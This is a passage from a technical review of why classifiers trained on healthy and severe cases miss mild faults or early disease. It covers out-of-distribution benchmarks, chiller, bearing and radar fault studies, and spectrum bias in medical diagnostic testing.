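Whether the relative distance would help detect mild faults depends on which features the severe faults in the training set shift. If severe faults shift the same feature by 10 in the example with 100 features, the relative distance catches about 72% of mild faults instead of 5%. But if severe faults shift only a different feature, the subtraction cancels the one feature that reveals the mild fault, and the detection rate drops to 1%, no better than chance. The relative distance can therefore fail for the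 same reason as the classifier, which is that a feature that doesn't separate the training classes is left out.

Training data that prevents confident errors on far inputs may not prevent them on closer ones. Hein and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of ordinary images and noise, and penalised confident predictions on the noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like those in CIFAR-10, it stayed at 76%.

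| | Far input | Intermediate case |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Far from every training class | Close to normal, or between normal and severe |
| Correct answer | Abstain, because no label fits or the measurements are unusable | A known label: faulty or diseased |
| Typical error | A confident label from any class | A confident "normal" |
| Checks that work | Limits on raw values; distance and density checks | A threshold based on normal cases, if the score ranks mild cases above normal ones; a direct test of a measurement that mild faults affect |
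| Extra data that would help | Noise or unrelated inputs, with training that penalises confidence on them | Labelled intermediate cases |

### Near and far inputs on image benchmarks

Researchers have compared near and far inputs mostly on photographs. They train a classifier on one collection, then mix test images from that collection with images from others. They use AUC to measure how well a score separates the two groups, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

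In 2021, several methods for detecting unfamiliar images scored almost 99% when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10 instead, the best published score was about 85%. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised this to 96% with a transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They also scored about 96% when they tried the task themselves, but did not claim this was the best a person could do.

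Adding one image from each of the ten unfamiliar classes to the training data raised the AUC further, to 98.7%, and adding ten from each raised it to 99.5%. This is encouraging for an engineer who can obtain only a few intermediate cases, but the network had probably already learned useful features for such images from ImageNet-21k, which contains many everyday objects. A network for chiller readings would not start with comparable features.

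*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 40 methods under the same rules and found no single best one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the simplest method scores each input by the probability of its top class. It reached 76% on near inputs and 85% on far ones. ASH, a newer method that prunes the network's internal activations, raised the far result by more than ten percentage points, to 96%, but the near result by only about two, to 78%.

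The size of that gap partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the groups. They found it hard to define "near" by meaning across ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the ImageNet test collections by how difficult each was for detectors. They sorted the collections for the CIFAR benchmarks by content instead, and the near inputs were not always harder. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the top-class probability scored 80% on near inputs and 78% on far ones.

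Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, avoided this problem by grouping image collections by their distance from the training images, measured using features from CLIP, a family of image and text models. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near inputs, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. This fits the constructed example, where a distance check worked well only for large shifts.

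Recent results still show a gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a method for models trained on images and text, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses 655 unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's own validation set. In the table, the harder images are those the benchmark labels "near" or, for *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, those in its new set.

| Source | Familiar images | AUC on harder images | AUC on easier images |
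|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ASH | ImageNet | 78% | 96% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | 84% | 97% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 100% |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | ImageNet | 84% | 96% |

The rows use different models and test images, so they do not measure progress over time. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* figures also overstate how well a typical detector does, since each is the best result from 21 detectors on that test set. The 2026 method reached 84% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, while Fort and colleagues had reported 96% in 2021 with a network trained specifically on CIFAR-100.

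Some detectors have improved for reasons unrelated to the test images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the Mahalanobis distance's uneven performance to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to the same length consistently improved the results across 44 models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed in how they were trained. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, no detector was best for all 56 versions. The basic measurements seem reproducible. When *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reran six of the OpenOOD detectors with new code, four came within 0.02 percentage points of the published averages on near inputs.

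Many of these papers also report "FPR95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they differ in which inputs they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts familiar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs missed by a detector that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

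### "Near" usually means a similar new class

In these benchmarks, a near input is usually something new that resembles the training classes. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near inputs as belonging to new classes and far inputs as also differing obviously in style. CIFAR-100's photographs of apples and bottles count as near for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 because both datasets contain small photographs of objects, but apples and bottles are not mild versions of CIFAR-10 classes such as cats or trucks.

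Medical researchers often use the word the same way. Kahya and colleagues consider a classifier that sorts lung cancers into two subtypes. Neither label is correct for a slide of a rarer disease, so the classifier should abstain and leave the slide to a pathologist. Mild retinopathy is different because it is an early stage of a disease that the classifier already has a label for. The severity-shift test in RETINA, a benchmark for retinopathy classifiers, is an exception to the usual meaning because it changes the stage of a known disease.

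A high score on a near out-of-distribution benchmark is only indirect evidence that a detector will find intermediate cases, because a new class may have distinctive features of its own, such as the handle of a cup, whereas a mild fault may have only a weaker version of a familiar symptom. Conversely, a better threshold may catch a mild fault that a distance check misses.

### Two ways to classify an intermediate case

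Researchers disagree about whether intermediate cases are out of distribution. Jin and colleagues count them as a special kind of out-of-distribution data, but make what they call a closed-world assumption, which restricts the problem to known faults. They exclude entirely new faults because the range of possible unfamiliar inputs is so large that it is hard to judge how effective a method is in general.

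An intermediate case can also count as a shift within a known class, since a mild leak is still a leak. Zhang and colleagues likewise classify blurred images as in-distribution, because a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. They found that out-of-distribution detectors performed much worse when the in-distribution test images included blurred or otherwise altered ones.

Under their formal definition, whether mild faults are out-of-distribution depends on their label. A distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has essentially none, where both distributions are over inputs together with their labels. In the example with one measurement, a reading of 3 with the label "fault" is extremely rare among the severe training cases but not impossible, so mild faults are in-distribution. If the engineer labels them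 "mild fault" instead, that label never occurs in training, so the same readings are out-of-distribution.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If intermediate cases are out of distribution, the natural response is to flag unfamiliar inputs, or inputs on which several models disagree, and send them to a person. This doesn't require any intermediate examples. But a check for unfamiliar inputs may also flag healthy machines running under new conditions, and it can miss the mild faults closest to normal.

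If intermediate cases are shifted examples of a known class, the detector should label them as faults. The engineer would then lower the alarm threshold, add measurements that respond to early faults, or collect intermediate examples for training. These steps address the two causes from the previous section, but they require some knowledge of what early faults look like and offer little protection against a new type of fault.

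The second view seems more useful for choosing a remedy, because an intermediate case has a correct label and is often too close to normal for a check for unfamiliar inputs to flag it. Jin and colleagues' own proposal to move the boundary towards the healthy cluster also fits this view.

### How to tell which failure an error is

When a detector makes a confident mistake, an engineer can look for the cause in this order:

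1. **Check the input and the correct answer.** Look for a broken sensor, a wrong unit or the wrong kind of image. If none of the detector's labels fits the case, the detector should have abstained.
2. **Measure the distance to the nearest training class.** Compare it with the distances of familiar cases that were not used for training, since training cases tend to look closer than new ones. If the input is farther away than 999 in 1,000 of them, treat it as a far input and add a limit on raw values or a distance check. If the distance is ordinary but no label fits, the input is probably a similar new class, which a distance check may not catch.
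3. **Compare the anomaly score with those of normal cases.** This step applies when the distance is ordinary and the correct label is a known fault or disease. If the score is higher than 99% of the scores of normal cases, the ranking is good and the threshold is too high.
4. **Test whether the measurements contain the missing information.** If the score also looks normal, train a simple classifier on some labelled cases of similar severity and on normal cases, and test it on others. If it separates them, the original detector relies on the wrong features. If it fails despite having enough examples, the detector probably needs a better sensor or a clearer image.

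Steps 3 and 4 work best on a group of similar errors because a single reading can be misleading. In the one-measurement example, the threshold was the only problem, yet a quarter of the mild faults scored below the 99th percentile of healthy machines.

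## What tests on machines found

In several studies, Jin's group at Berkeley withheld the middle severity levels of the RP-1043 chiller data from training and used them for testing. Their classifiers separated healthy from severe cases almost perfectly but missed about half of the mildest faults when the threshold allowed up to 1% false alarms.

### How a plain classifier labels mild chiller faults

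In their 2019 study of incipient building faults, Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network on healthy readings (severity level 0, or SL0) and on readings of six faults at a severe level (SL4). The network had seven labels, one for normal and one for each fault. It classified SL0 and SL4 readings well and recognised three of the six faults at SL3 with high confidence. At SL1, it misclassified all six, often with high confidence.

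The next table shows its diagnoses for SL1 and SL2, counting every label with a probability above 20%. The "dropout" columns are for a second network, described below.

| Actual fault | SL1, plain network | SL1, dropout | SL2, plain network | SL2, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low evaporator flow | normal | normal, evaporator flow, leak | normal, evaporator flow | evaporator flow, leak |
| Low condenser flow | fouling | normal, condenser flow, fouling | condenser flow, fouling | condenser flow, fouling |
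| Refrigerant leak | normal | normal, leak, overcharge, fouling | normal | normal, leak |
| Overcharge | normal | normal, overcharge | normal | normal, overcharge |
| Condenser fouling | normal | normal, leak, overcharge, fouling | normal | normal, fouling |
| Foreign gas | overcharge | normal, overcharge, fouling, gas | overcharge | overcharge, gas |

The plain network labeled leaks, overcharging and fouling as normal at both levels. Readings for these faults are the closest to healthy ones. Even at SL3, its predictions were uncertain about whether a leak or a fouled condenser was a fault. It labeled a slight shortage of condenser water or a little foreign gas as the wrong fault, which would still have raised an alarm. According to the study's text, it also labeled the mildest evaporator-flow fault as the wrong fault, but the study's table gives that label as "normal".

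These results show which label was most common under each condition. The study does not report what share of individual readings the network missed, so the results do not give detection rates.

Jin and colleagues hoped to find the missed faults by measuring the network's uncertainty. They used a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, so the same reading gives a slightly different answer on every pass. They made 100 passes per reading and treated a large spread in the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

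The researchers had no intermediate cases for choosing the dropout rate, so they raised it until the answers on the training conditions, SL0 and SL4, began to deteriorate quickly. They settled on switching off 10% of the units. A rate of 50% damaged the results even on the training conditions.

The dropout network listed every label whose probability averaged above 20% or had a relatively large spread. The correct fault was on the list in all 12 cases in the table, which is an improvement for a technician who already knows that something is wrong. But "normal" was also on the list for every SL1 fault, and leaks and fouling produced the same list of four labels.

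Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this method, so it is also unclear how often it would raise suspicion about a healthy chiller. They report that the spread was small on healthy readings like those in training. However, they used a relative threshold, counting a label's spread as large if its standard deviation was more than 10% of that of all the labels. The seven probabilities must add up to 1, so the six fault probabilities together vary at least as much as the normal one. If "all the labels" means the sum of the seven standard deviations, the faults account for at least half of that sum, or more than 8% each on average. At least one fault would then probably pass the 10% mark on a typical healthy reading, however small the overall spread.

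### Detection rates on unseen severities

*Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough* (Jin and colleagues, July 2020) reports the larger test, which did measure false alarms. Jin and colleagues again trained only on SL0 and SL4, this time with 20,272 readings, and tested on SL1 to SL3 and on healthy readings from unfamiliar operating conditions. Without those healthy readings, a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored too well.

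They compared three kinds of ensemble:

- **Random forests**, which average many decision trees. A decision tree sorts a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its measurements.
- **Neural-network ensembles**, which average several separately trained networks.
- **Dropout ensembles**, which average repeated passes through one network, as in the 2019 study.

Each member of the random forests and neural-network ensembles learned from a random part of the training data, so that the members would differ. The ensembles had between 1 and 64 members.

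Jin and colleagues chose among the models without using SL1 to SL3, as an engineer without intermediate cases would have to. The versions they tried included 21,060 of the random forest and 120,960 of the neural-network ensemble, counting the same trained model with a different threshold as a separate version. They grouped the versions by false-alarm rate on the training data and, from each group, kept up to 100 that missed the fewest SL4 faults. For the main chiller results, they considered only models with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

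The classifiers were almost perfect at the two extremes, SL0 and SL4. Even a single neural network caught nearly 100% of SL4 faults, and random forests approached 100% as they grew. Tests using only SL0 and SL4 data would therefore not have revealed the problem with intermediate faults.

Detection of intermediate faults depended heavily on how the detector turned its probabilities into an alarm. Jin and colleagues compared choosing the most probable label with using a threshold based on the scores of normal cases. With large random forests, the threshold caught about 15 percentage points more of the intermediate chiller faults, with little effect on false alarms. The gain was smaller for neural networks.

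This is good evidence that part of the failure on the chiller came from a misplaced threshold. The trees and their training data were the same under both rules, so the scores already contained information about milder faults that the most-probable-label rule discarded. Even with the better threshold, the supervised models caught only around 50% of the mildest faults (SL1), at false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 1%. The tests do not show whether the other half were undetectable from these sixteen measurements or the classifiers relied on the wrong ones.

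Jin's dissertation repeated the test with a wider range of severe faults, adding SL3 to the training data alongside SL0 and SL4. He put all six faults into one class and withheld SL1 and SL2. Except for some single decision trees, the models missed almost no severe faults, but they still easily mistook early faults for normal readings. When he raised the permitted false-alarm rate in steps from 1% to 10%, the models caught more early faults at every step without getting worse at detecting severe ones.

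### Why larger ensembles missed more of the mildest faults

Larger ensembles caught fewer SL1 faults when Jin and colleagues used the most probable label, but slightly more when they used the threshold based on normal cases. The decrease contradicts engineers' usual expectation that an ensemble improves as it grows.

To find out why, Jin and colleagues examined a random forest and a neural-network ensemble, each with 64 members. Each member was trained on 14 of the 16 measurements and 80% of the training readings. The members differed widely in how many SL1 faults they detected. Those with false-alarm and miss rates below 2% on the training data all detected more than the full ensemble did, so the weaker members had lowered the average. The researchers concluded that removing weak members before averaging would have helped.

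An engineer could do this without any intermediate cases, because the 2% limits apply only to SL0 and SL4. So tests on the two extremes can expose some bad models.

Averaging can also lower detection when no member of the ensemble is especially weak. Suppose that 64 decision trees err independently, and each has a 40% chance of labelling a particular mild fault correctly. A majority of the trees will label it correctly only about 4% of the time, because each tree is more likely to be wrong than right, and voting makes the more likely answer nearly certain to win.

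If each tree mislabels a healthy reading 2% of the time, an alarm that requires only five of the 64 votes has a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and catches the mild fault almost every time. The same ensemble can therefore do worse than a single tree under one voting rule and much better under another. Both effects are weaker in practice, because real trees learn from overlapping data and make many of the same mistakes.

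Jin found in his dissertation that ensembles of up to 25 members generally missed fewer early faults than single models, especially when the members were decision trees. This does not fit easily with the earlier decline, but the two tests differed in several ways. The dissertation's models were also trained on SL3, and they did not divide the probability of a fault among six labels.

Jin and colleagues also tried adding the disagreement among members to the score. For a label with average probability μ and standard deviation σ across the members, they used

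- score for "normal" = μ − σ
- score for each fault = μ + σ

Disagreement thus counts against "normal" and in favour of a fault. This made almost no difference to detection, perhaps because the average already falls when some members disagree, but it did help to identify which fault was present. In large random forests, the correct label was among the top two for almost 60% of SL1 faults. Counting the top two is reasonable because, once another rule has raised an alarm, a technician can ignore "normal" in first place and look at the label below it. The group's August 2020 paper, *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, also deals with disagreement, which a later section covers.

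Dropout ensembles did slightly worse than the other two kinds, and adding passes through the network barely changed their detection rate. In the example Jin and colleagues examined, the passes gave nearly identical results, so averaging them could help little. The main advantage of dropout ensembles is that they require only one trained network.

### Comparison with detectors trained only on normal data

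Jin and colleagues tested two normal-only detectors, autoencoders and one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the healthy readings. Normal-only detectors might seem better suited to mild faults because they aren't trained on severe ones. The researchers used SL4 faults to choose the best settings for both, so that the normal-only and supervised detectors had access to the same data.

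On the chiller, autoencoders caught around 50% of SL1 faults, about the same as the supervised models. They caught far fewer faults from SL2 to SL4. One-class support vector machines did slightly worse than autoencoders. The poor result on SL4 surprised Jin and colleagues, who had chosen the settings based on performance on SL4 faults.

The severe examples did no visible harm at SL1 and helped a lot from SL2 upwards. This supports the group's speculation that severe faults contain information about milder ones. It also suggests that many chiller faults shift the same measurements at SL2 as at SL4, which is when training on the extremes works.

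The comparison was uneven because Jin and colleagues tried tens of thousands of versions of most supervised models, but only 704 of the autoencoder and 2,501 of the one-class support vector machine. The best 100 models from a much larger collection are likely to be better, even if the underlying method is not. Jin's dissertation also found that one-class support vector machines did worse than supervised models on both early and severe faults, and that combining several of them brought little improvement. He still considered normal-only methods worth further research.

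### Wine ratings as a substitute for severity

To check their results on other data, Jin and colleagues used a collection of Portuguese white wines. Each wine has 11 physical and chemical measurements and a quality rating out of 10. They treated the rating as a severity scale:

| Rating | Severity level |
|---|---|
| 8 or above | SL0 ("normal") |
| 7 | SL1 |
| 6 | SL2 |
| 5 | SL3 |
| 4 or below | SL4 |

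The classifiers were again trained only on normal and severe cases. With large random forests, the threshold based on normal cases detected about 35 percentage points more of the intermediate wines than the rule of choosing the most probable label. Supervised models outperformed both methods that used only normal cases by at least 20 points at every level.

The gain of 35 points on the wines came with a higher limit on false alarms than the gain of 15 points on the chiller. High accuracy was harder to reach on the wines, so Jin and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10% instead of 1%.

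The training set also contained only 141 normal wines. A 10% limit on false alarms depends on the 14 wines with the most suspicious scores, and sampling error alone gives the resulting false-alarm rate a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A 1% limit would have depended on one or two wines. Larger ensembles raised slightly more false alarms on the normal test wines. Jin and colleagues suspected that the 141 wines did not represent good wines in general, and their plots of the individual measurements showed that the training and test wines only partly overlapped.

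The wine results show that the threshold effect is not limited to one chiller, but they provide little evidence about how faults develop in machines. A wine rated 7 is a good wine, not one in the early stages of becoming a wine rated 4. The ratings also come from people's taste, while the chiller's severity levels come from measured changes to the machine.

### Swapping an early and a more developed bearing fault

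Bearings support the rotating shafts of motors and gearboxes, and their faults develop gradually. *Airborne Sound Analysis for the Detection of Bearing Faults in Railway Vehicles* (Kreuzer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports the test most similar to the chiller experiments. The researchers fitted artificially damaged bearings to one car of a commuter train and left healthy bearings in another. They recorded both cars on two four-hour trips, using microphones about 30 cm from the motors and gearboxes.

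Kreuzer and colleagues trained a small neural network on sound clips from two damaged motor bearings, one with pitting at a very early stage and the other with slightly more developed fatigue damage. It classified about 99% of new clips correctly. When they trained it on only one damaged bearing and a healthy counterpart, then tested it on the other pair, accuracy fell to just under 93%, whichever pair they trained it on.

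The errors differed between the two directions, but the paper explains them inconsistently. It defines the healthy class as "positive", so the true positive rate is the share of healthy clips that the network recognised. Yet it explains the results as if "positive" meant damaged. The table shows what the published rates mean under each reading.

| Trained on | Tested on | If "positive" means healthy | If "positive" means damaged |
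|---|---|---|---|
| More developed fault | Early fault | 97.5% detected, 12.6% false alarms | 87.4% detected, 2.5% false alarms |
| Early fault | More developed fault | 87.2% detected, 1.4% false alarms | 98.6% detected, 12.8% false alarms |

Kreuzer and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on the more developed fault misses more cases of the early one. The last column fits this suggestion, but under the definition they state, the network missed more faults after training on the early fault than after training on the more developed one.

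Even if the last column is right, severity may not be the cause. The type of damage, the axle, the microphone and the healthy bearing used for comparison all changed along with the stage of damage. There was only one bearing of each kind, and the more developed fault was still far from severe. The study shows that a detector can recognise a bearing fault it was not trained on, but gives only weak evidence about whether severity matters.

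### Radar faults at two severities

In a newer test, described in *Rad-R*, Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026) created four faults in a car's radar, each at a mild and a severe level: vibration at 20 or 40 Hz, misalignment by 5° or 10°, a cover blocking 30% or 60% of the radar, and copper tape over 6 or 10 of its 16 receiving antennas. They checked each level with a separate physical measurement.

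Each classifier's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the healthy state and the four faults. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

When training and test data came from different parts of the same recordings, the best models scored above 0.98. When the models were trained on one severity and tested on the other, the best score was 0.663 and one model scored 0.49. These scores are optimistic because Mallick and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on the test data during training.

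Networks that used the raw radar signal scored highest in tests within recordings but lowest in tests across severities. An engineer who chose a model by its score on familiar severities would therefore have picked one of the worst for unfamiliar ones.

Severity explains only part of the fall in scores. Each combination of fault and severity had its own five-minute recording, so a change of severity was also a change of recording. The raw signal contains small calibration offsets that stay nearly constant within a recording, and a network can learn these instead of the fault. When Mallick and colleagues changed the input to remove these offsets and differences in overall signal strength, one network's score rose from 0.545 to 0.612. Their dataset has only one healthy recording, so it is hard to know how the models would classify a healthy radar on another day.

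The scores also combine results from classifiers trained on mild faults and tested on severe ones with results from the reverse, and both missing a fault and mistaking one fault for another count as errors. The scores show that the classifiers did not transfer well between severities, but not how often they missed mild faults.

### Studies that train on every severity level

Many studies of "early" or "severity-aware" fault detection include every severity level in training and test whether a classifier can tell the levels apart. *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (Rigas, Papachristou and colleagues, 2024) reports perfect F1 scores for detecting faults on two standard datasets, and 100% on most other tasks, which included grading severity. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing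 Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) found that a model confused levels of chipping more often as its training data shrank. Neither result shows how a classifier would label a level left out of training altogether.

High scores on bearing data may also depend on how researchers divide the recordings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) found that models generalised poorly to bearings that were not in the training data.

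These studies can still show how hard mild faults are to detect when training includes them. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested detectors for damaged drone blades by holding out one of 18 flights at a time. Its method had an AUC of 0.919 for blades with 10% damage but only 0.803 for blades with 5% damage. The figures are imprecise because there were so few flights, but they suggest that some of the misses on the chiller would probably remain even if the training set contained every severity level.

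Bearing research also offers a physical reason to expect the wrong choice of features. Ince, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Early Bearing Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery*, used recordings of bearings that ran until they failed. Experts had labelled the vibrations as healthy, early, moderate or severe according to three frequency zones:

| Condition | Shaft-speed zone | Bearing-defect zone | Natural-resonance zone |
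|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | present | absent | absent |
| Early fault | present | absent | present |
| Moderate fault | present | present | stronger |
| Severe fault | stronger | more pronounced | stronger |

A classifier trained on healthy and severe bearings could separate them by the defect frequencies alone. It would then label an early fault normal, because those frequencies have not yet appeared, and lowering its threshold would not help. A classifier that relied on the resonance zone could catch the same fault. Ince and colleagues trained on all four conditions, so their results cannot show which zone a network would use if it were trained without the early and moderate examples.

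A researcher could answer that question with the same recordings by withholding those two levels from training. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) specifies a test of this type for faults in small networked devices, in which intermediate or extreme severities appear only at test time. The test is meant to show whether a diagnostic system has learned the structure of a disturbance or only memorised the strengths at which engineers introduced it.

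## What tests in medicine found

Medical researchers have known since the 1970s that a diagnostic test can be very accurate on very sick patients and very healthy volunteers but less accurate in an ordinary clinic. This problem, called spectrum bias, comes from how researchers evaluate a test, so it can affect even a blood test that involves no training. There is less medical evidence on whether training on severe cases makes a classifier worse at finding mild disease. One large experiment on retina images did the reverse, training on moderate disease and testing on severe disease.

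### How spectrum bias arises

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. One reason was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. The paper's examples were a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors had used to look for bacterial infections.

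Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the detection rate and "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate. Testing mainly on severe cases inflates sensitivity. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases, 60% of moderate ones and 25% of mild ones. A study of severe cases would report a sensitivity of 95%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have severe disease, 30% moderate and 60% mild, the same test would detect 42.5% of cases.

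Using very healthy people as controls inflates a test's measured specificity. If a test gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy volunteers but 15% of people with other illnesses that cause similar symptoms, a study that uses only the volunteers as controls will report a false alarm rate of 2%, even though doctors mostly order the test for people with symptoms.

Spectrum bias is common in case-control studies, which recruit patients and controls separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, explains that these studies don't begin with people whose disease status is unknown, so they tend to include more clear-cut cases than those seen in practice. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call the patients "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy".

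Researchers can also leave out difficult cases when they choose which patients to enrol. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not do this reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they excluded patients who were hard to scan or whose results were ambiguous.

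Dropping unclear results from the analysis has a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries, this rule gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling unclear results gave 0.96 to 0.99.

### The measured size of the bias

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, compared 184 studies that had evaluated 218 tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of an alarm among people with the disease divided by the odds of an alarm among people without it:

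diagnostic odds ratio = [D / (1 − D)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

The diagnostic odds ratio is [D/(1 − D)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)], where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. A test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a ratio of 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. A test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1.

A relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio under one study design divided by the ratio under another. Lijmer and colleagues found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that recruited patients and a separate control group, compared with studies of an ordinary clinical population. This was the largest effect they reported for any design flaw. In the example, using a separate control group would raise the diagnostic odds ratio from 36 to 108.

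The next table shows how a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3 affects the detection rate if the false-alarm rate stays the same. The ratio does not mean that the test looks three times as accurate.

| Detection rate in a clinical population | Detection rate in a study with an odds ratio three times as high |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 95% | 98% |

In the example, a fall in the false alarm rate from 10% to about 4% could produce the same increase on its own. In practice, both rates may change.

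Reviews often misstate these ratios as multiples of accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues write that case-control designs overestimate a test's performance "by threefold" and that enrolling patients selectively overestimates accuracy by 50%. The second figure comes from a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.5, which would raise a reported detection rate from 80% to 86% if specificity stayed the same. A 50% increase would raise it to 120%, which is impossible. Pavlou and colleagues also write that MRI was 14 times as accurate for ruptured breast implants in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. If accuracy meant the percentage of correct results, MRI could have been right at most 7% of the time in women without symptoms. As an odds ratio, the same figure could describe a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% in women without symptoms, and about 90%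 for both in women with symptoms.

The figure of 3.0 measures the effect of recruiting cases and controls separately, not of severity alone, because a case-control study can include mild cases. Researchers later examined 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. Only five of those studies had compared severe cases with healthy controls. Their relative diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3. Across that interval, the reported detection rate for a test with a true rate of 80% would range from 71% to 99%. The bias was large for a laboratory test for one type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

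The direction of the bias is better established than its size. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect estimates of accuracy. The sources of bias it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

Individual meta-analyses don't always show the higher accuracy that spectrum bias predicts for studies with healthy controls. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026) pooled studies of software that looks for dying bone in the hip. Eight studies with healthy controls had a diagnostic odds ratio of 111, while four with controls who had other diseases had a ratio of 423. The detection rates also differed, at 89% and 95% respectively. The choice of controls does not directly affect how many patients the software detects, so the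 two groups of studies probably also differed in their patients, scans or software.

*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) removed four studies that had enrolled controls not suspected of having the disease, and concluded that this did not materially change the results. The five remaining studies gave a sensitivity of 80%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%, and their diagnostic odds ratio could have been anywhere from 69 to 1,130. With so much uncertainty, the comparison could easily have missed a bias as large as the one Lijmer and colleagues found.

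### Biased evaluation and harmful training data

Spectrum bias and extremes-only training often occur together because researchers usually split one dataset into training and test cases. If that dataset has no mild cases, the classifier isn't trained on them and the test doesn't measure how it labels them.

The earlier example with one measurement separates the two problems. In it, healthy readings centre on 0, mild cases on 3 and severe cases on 10. Each classifier in the table puts its boundary halfway between the two groups it learned from.

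| Training cases | False alarms | Severe cases caught | Mild cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and severe | almost 0% | almost 100% | 2% |
| Healthy and mild | 7% | almost 100% | 93% |

On a test set of only healthy and severe cases, the first classifier would appear better because it detects the same severe cases with fewer false alarms. A researcher who relied on that test would choose it, even though it misses 98% of mild cases. Adding mild cases to the test set would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require a lower threshold or different training data.

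The odds ratios of Lijmer and colleagues compare reported accuracy under different study designs, mostly for tests that were not trained on the study's patients, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how much harm extreme training data does. Extreme cases can affect the test itself as well as its measured accuracy when researchers use the study's own results to set the cutoff for a positive test. A cutoff chosen on severe patients and healthy controls may be too high for mild disease, and doctors who adopt the test will also adopt the cutoff.

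Reviews of medical AI usually discuss both problems without testing them separately. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) warn that software companies' collections of chest X-rays may contain too many images with obvious disease, which can inflate reported performance. They prefer evidence from independent evaluations and routine screening.

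Nguyen and colleagues come closer to the training problem in their concern that models trained on adults would miss more tuberculosis cases in children. Adults with tuberculosis often have lung cavities that are visible on an X-ray, while children more often have swollen lymph nodes or slight changes in the lungs. A model that relied on cavities would depend on a feature that many children with the disease don't have, but the review does not include an experiment that tests this. The World Health Organization recommends the software only for people aged 15 and over.

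### Alzheimer's classifiers and mild cognitive impairment

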